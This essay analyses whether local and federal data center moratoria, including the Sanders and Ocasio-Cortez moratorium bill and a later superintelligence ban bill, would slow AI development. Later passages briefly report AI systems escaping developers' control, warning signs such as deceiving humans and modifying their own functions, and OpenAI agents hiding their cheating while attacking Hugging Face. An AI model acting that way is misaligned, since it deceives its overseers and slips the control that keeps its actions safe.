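Local opposition is a blunt way to slow AI development, because a town votes on whether to allow a data center, not on what its computers will do. Some people who want slower AI support the data center fights anyway, mainly because public anger could push Congress to regulate AI. Several writers who worry about catastrophic risks from AI think an alliance with local opponents would achieve little or even backfire.

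### The federal moratorium bill

The most ambitious attempt to join the two causes is the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, introduced in Congress on March 25. His office called it "a reasonable pause to the development of AI" in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*.

The bill would stop the construction of AI data centers, including those already under way, and upgrades to existing ones. A site counts as an AI data center if it meets either of two tests:

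- Its operator uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale," which the bill doesn't define.
- It can draw more than 20 megawatts, and it either delivers at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers or cools individual components with liquid.

The second test targets AI hardware, since ordinary server racks usually draw much less power. Neither test separates sites that train new models from sites that run existing ones for customers. Existing data centers could keep operating and training models. But the bill counts server racks as part of the data center, so the ban on upgrades might also stop companies from replacing old chips with better ones. That would make the bill much stricter than a typical local moratorium.

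The moratorium has no end date. To lift it, Congress would have to pass one or more laws that expressly end it and that ensure three things:

- Federal officials review and approve AI products before companies release them.
- Workers share in the economic gains from AI, partly through policies that prevent job losses.
- New data centers don't raise consumers' electricity bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment. They also get no subsidies, create union jobs and need the consent of the communities they affect.

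Some of these conditions may be impossible to meet if taken literally, since almost any large building does some environmental harm. A later Congress could also repeal the moratorium even if none of them had been met. The moratorium would therefore end when enough legislators wanted it to, whether or not AI had become safer.

The bill's stated reasons are mostly about AI rather than data centers. Its first finding lists ten business leaders and experts, including the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who sees a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will "wipe us out." Only one of the ten entries, on Meta's site in Louisiana, is about a data center's size and power use. The second finding lists people in the industry who have supported regulation or a pause. Two of them, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, said they would support slowing down if other countries did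 too.

The bill would take effect even if no other country passed comparable laws, and it would ban exports of chips and computers for AI data centers to any country without them. Few if any countries have such laws, so the ban would apply to close allies as well as China.

Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, introduced the House version on June 24 with nine cosponsors. LegiScan's tracking page, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), showed no action on either bill beyond referral to committee as of late August. Both will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. In Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*, a forecaster with a strong record put the bill's chance of passing at "less than zero."

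### Who wants an alliance

Environmental groups asked for a national moratorium before Sen. Bernie Sanders did. According to an article that Sanders's office republished, more than 200 groups led by Food & Water Watch wrote to congressional leaders in December 2025, citing electricity bills and climate change, and Sanders was the first lawmaker to back them. Food & Water Watch's *500+ Groups from 47 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026) reports that more than 520 organizations had signed a similar letter by June 2026. That letter is mainly about pollution, water and power prices, but it also attributes lost jobs and economic concentration to AI.

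The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, wants a national moratorium because local ones can push projects into neighboring areas. The institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* cites an xAI project that met resistance in Memphis and moved across the state line into Mississippi. The institute wants the moratorium to have a time limit, which the Sanders bill lacks.

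Some conservatives have joined too. Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, have both campaigned against data centers, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Amy Kremer, a longtime Trump supporter, is organizing conservatives against AI companies through the group Humans First. She helped hold a protest against a data center of the cloud company CoreWeave, according to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*.

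Unions have mostly fought AI through their contracts. Brian Merchant, who writes about labor and technology, told Understanding AI he doubted that the head of the AFL-CIO, the country's largest union federation, could say clearly what AI policy the federation wants. He also said Sanders's talk of human extinction was "alienating among certain people on the labor left."

People who worry about AI catastrophe are divided on this question. David Krueger, a University of Montreal professor who founded the campaign group Evitable, wants to stop AI development. Krueger (2026) argued in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* that voters want a pause on AI itself, but that the way to get one is to target chips. Andy Masley, known for rebutting claims about AI's environmental harm, also fears advanced AI but thinks the data center backlash is neutral or somewhat bad for safety.

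### The case for using data center fights

Local opposition appeals to AI safety campaigners mainly because it can draw large numbers of people. The largest AI safety protest in US history, in San Francisco in March 2026, drew about 200 people. Hundreds came to a single planning meeting about a data center in Howell Township, Michigan, which has around 8,000 residents.

Data centers are also easier to find than most parts of the AI industry. Anyone can see one from the road or in a satellite image, while a company can change a model without outsiders knowing. Local officials can already refuse a rezoning, so opponents don't need Congress to pass anything.

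A delay could also allow time for better policy. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI*, opposes the bill but accepts that a pause of 6 to 12 months might leave important decisions to a more competent president. The benefit depends on what governments and researchers do with the time, because a delay alone would only postpone the risks a little.

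Opposition might also influence AI policy without limiting computing power. A national moratorium would give residents a break from construction and give legislators who want it lifted a reason to negotiate over AI safety, child protection or jobs. Shakeel Hashim considers the bill badly drafted, but wrote in Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* that populism may be the only way to get politicians to consider extinction risks.

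A more modest proposal is to add AI rules to local bans. *Why not take the AI fight to the ground*, a June 2026 LessWrong post, gives the example of asking a county commissioner to include a clause against releasing untested AI models in the county. The county might have no power to enforce the clause, but debating it would make people think about what an "untested model" is. Even a failed ballot measure would put the question before many voters.

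It is hard to tell whether anger at data centers has produced stronger AI proposals. Sanders proposed a moratorium on data center construction in March and a ban on superintelligence in September, but he attributed the later bill to incidents in which AI systems had escaped their developers' control. He might have proposed it even without opposition to data centers.

### Objections and replies

A zoning vote doesn't distinguish between frontier training, which produces the most capable new models, and ordinary cloud computing. Masley estimates that frontier training takes place at about a dozen campuses, and he knows of no refusal that has affected one. Opposition can still affect very large AI sites. Saline Township refused a campus meant for OpenAI and Oracle, although the developer revived the project within about a month. The Stargate campus in New Mexico may open two years later than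 Oracle promised, partly because of opposition. But opponents didn't target either site for the kind of AI work planned there.

If opposition reduces a company's computing power, the company can still decide which uses to cut. Suppose it uses 400 megawatts for developing models and 600 for customers, then loses 100. It can cut customers' share to 500 and keep developing models at the same pace. Masley considers this a bad trade for safety, because the models keep improving while the public has less chance to see what they can do. One reply is that customers help pay for new models, so a company can't cut their share indefinitely. But a shortage also lets the company charge them more.

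The reduction in computing power may be small. Masley cites an estimate by Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, that a one-year ban in one state would delay AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours, even if none of the blocked data centers moved. If progress followed computing power, which doubles about every nine months, a 10-hour delay would mean losing about 0.1 percent of that power. The estimate can't be right for every state, since Texas has about a quarter of the country's planned AI construction.

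Projects can also move, as some have after being refused, and the new location may have weaker oversight. Masley notes that sending data centers abroad would let companies do more outside the reach of US law. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* argues that moratoria won't slow the industry's national momentum. Supporters of a federal bill reply that a national rule with export controls would prevent moves both within the country and abroad. Masley agrees that this combination could be good policy and calls it the main way he could be wrong. Hashim is more skeptical of the bill's export controls, which he calls "at best a stopgap solution" without an international treaty.

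If developers pay for the grid and use less water, many opponents may have nothing left to demand, and the coalition might break up. Koyama and colleagues found four themes in Reddit posts against data centers, and none of them was catastrophic risk. Masley points to a Heatmap poll that asked people to explain their opposition in their own words. Very few gave a reason that AI safety advocates would recognize as their own.

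These findings count against Krueger's view that voters mainly want a pause on AI, but they don't rule it out. Brookings describes data centers as a proxy for AI, because they are its most visible form. In Heatmap's May survey, a majority of respondents supported a nationwide halt, which also suggests that local concessions wouldn't satisfy everyone.

Safety advocates would also have little power within the coalition. The policy writer Anton Leicht, whom Transformer cites, argues that environmental and labor groups have bigger lobbies and will prevail when the coalition has to make trade-offs. The two camps have already backed rival candidates. In a North Carolina primary in March 2026, Sanders endorsed Nida Allam, while a super PAC led by the AI safety advocate Brad Carson supported the incumbent, Valerie Foushee, who narrowly won.

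Voters could come to see a data center ban as the toughest position on AI. Masley fears that politicians who support one will get credit for acting, and that there will then be less interest in regulating the models. The post *Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI* adds that Sanders's bill could tie AI safety to left-wing politics and weak environmental claims. The worry about partisanship looks weaker now than in March, because many Republican voters have since backed restrictions.

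On the left, Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026) calls a moratorium a "massive strategic blunder" that would probably concentrate wealth further. A moratorium could do this by protecting companies that already own data centers from new competitors.

Finally, rival countries could keep building. *Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI* argues that a US-only pause wouldn't slow China. A related dispute is whether one AI company should stop on its own. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, argues for working toward a global pause. If that fails, he wants the most safety-minded companies to have a lead they can use for safety research just before building superintelligence, and he thinks stopping early would waste it. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, replies that a company could stop training, see whether others follow,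 and resume if they don't.

Irving's reply works less well for data centers. A company that pauses training can restart it quickly, but one that stops construction may have to wait a year or more for the missing buildings. A country that halted construction to encourage others would therefore lose more if they didn't follow.

### Compared with a direct limit

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, proposed a more direct limit in September 2026. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently ban AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules and a review process. Individuals who break the law could face up to 20 years in prison.

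*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that several employees of AI companies support the bill, including the OpenAI safety researcher Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe. But Casar says some people in the industry oppose a mandatory US pause without an international agreement, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, wants "a more measured approach." The bill is unlikely to pass Congress.

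| | Aimed at the risky activity? | Can inspectors verify it? | Can it end when conditions are met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local refusal or moratorium | No, it covers data centers whatever they run | Construction is easy to see, use is not | It ends by date or local vote, not because AI is safer |
| Data center moratorium bill | Partly, it covers AI hardware but not training specifically | Yes for construction, with federal inspections | Only if Congress passes another law |
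| Superintelligence bill | Yes, but its definitions are broad | Only with access to companies' models | The pause can end, but the ban is permanent |
| International agreement | It could be | It would need monitoring in every country involved | Yes, if the parties agree on conditions |

The superintelligence bill targets the danger its sponsors fear most directly, but a dangerous ability is harder to define than a data center. The bill also bans systems that show certain warning signs, which Roll Call lists as helping to design weapons of mass destruction, deceiving humans and modifying their own functions. Some existing systems may already show these signs. In July 2026, OpenAI agents tried to hide their cheating while attacking the company Hugging Face, according to Axios. A regulator would have to decide how much deception triggers the ban.

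Data centers are most useful to a direct limit on AI development as places to verify compliance. The LessWrong post against the Sanders moratorium proposes a treaty that bans superintelligence, with international monitoring of computing in data centers, much as inspectors monitor nuclear sites. Masley warns that if local opposition led companies to spread their computing over many smaller buildings, governments would find it harder to know where frontier training happens. The federal moratorium bill wouldn't provide that information, because it requires reports on each site's water, noise, emissions and wages, but not on its chips or the models it trains.

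Companies have made some progress toward a negotiated limit, but governments have made less. In September the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made new commitments as part of a proposed slowdown, according to the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026). The same month, President Trump told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, called for an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards.

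A direct limit can also set a test for when development may resume. The moratorium bill quotes a statement, backed by Hinton and fellow AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, that would bar superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely. Sanders didn't make that test a condition for lifting the moratorium. A county couldn't usefully apply it either, because its objections to data center noise would remain even if scientists reached such a consensus.
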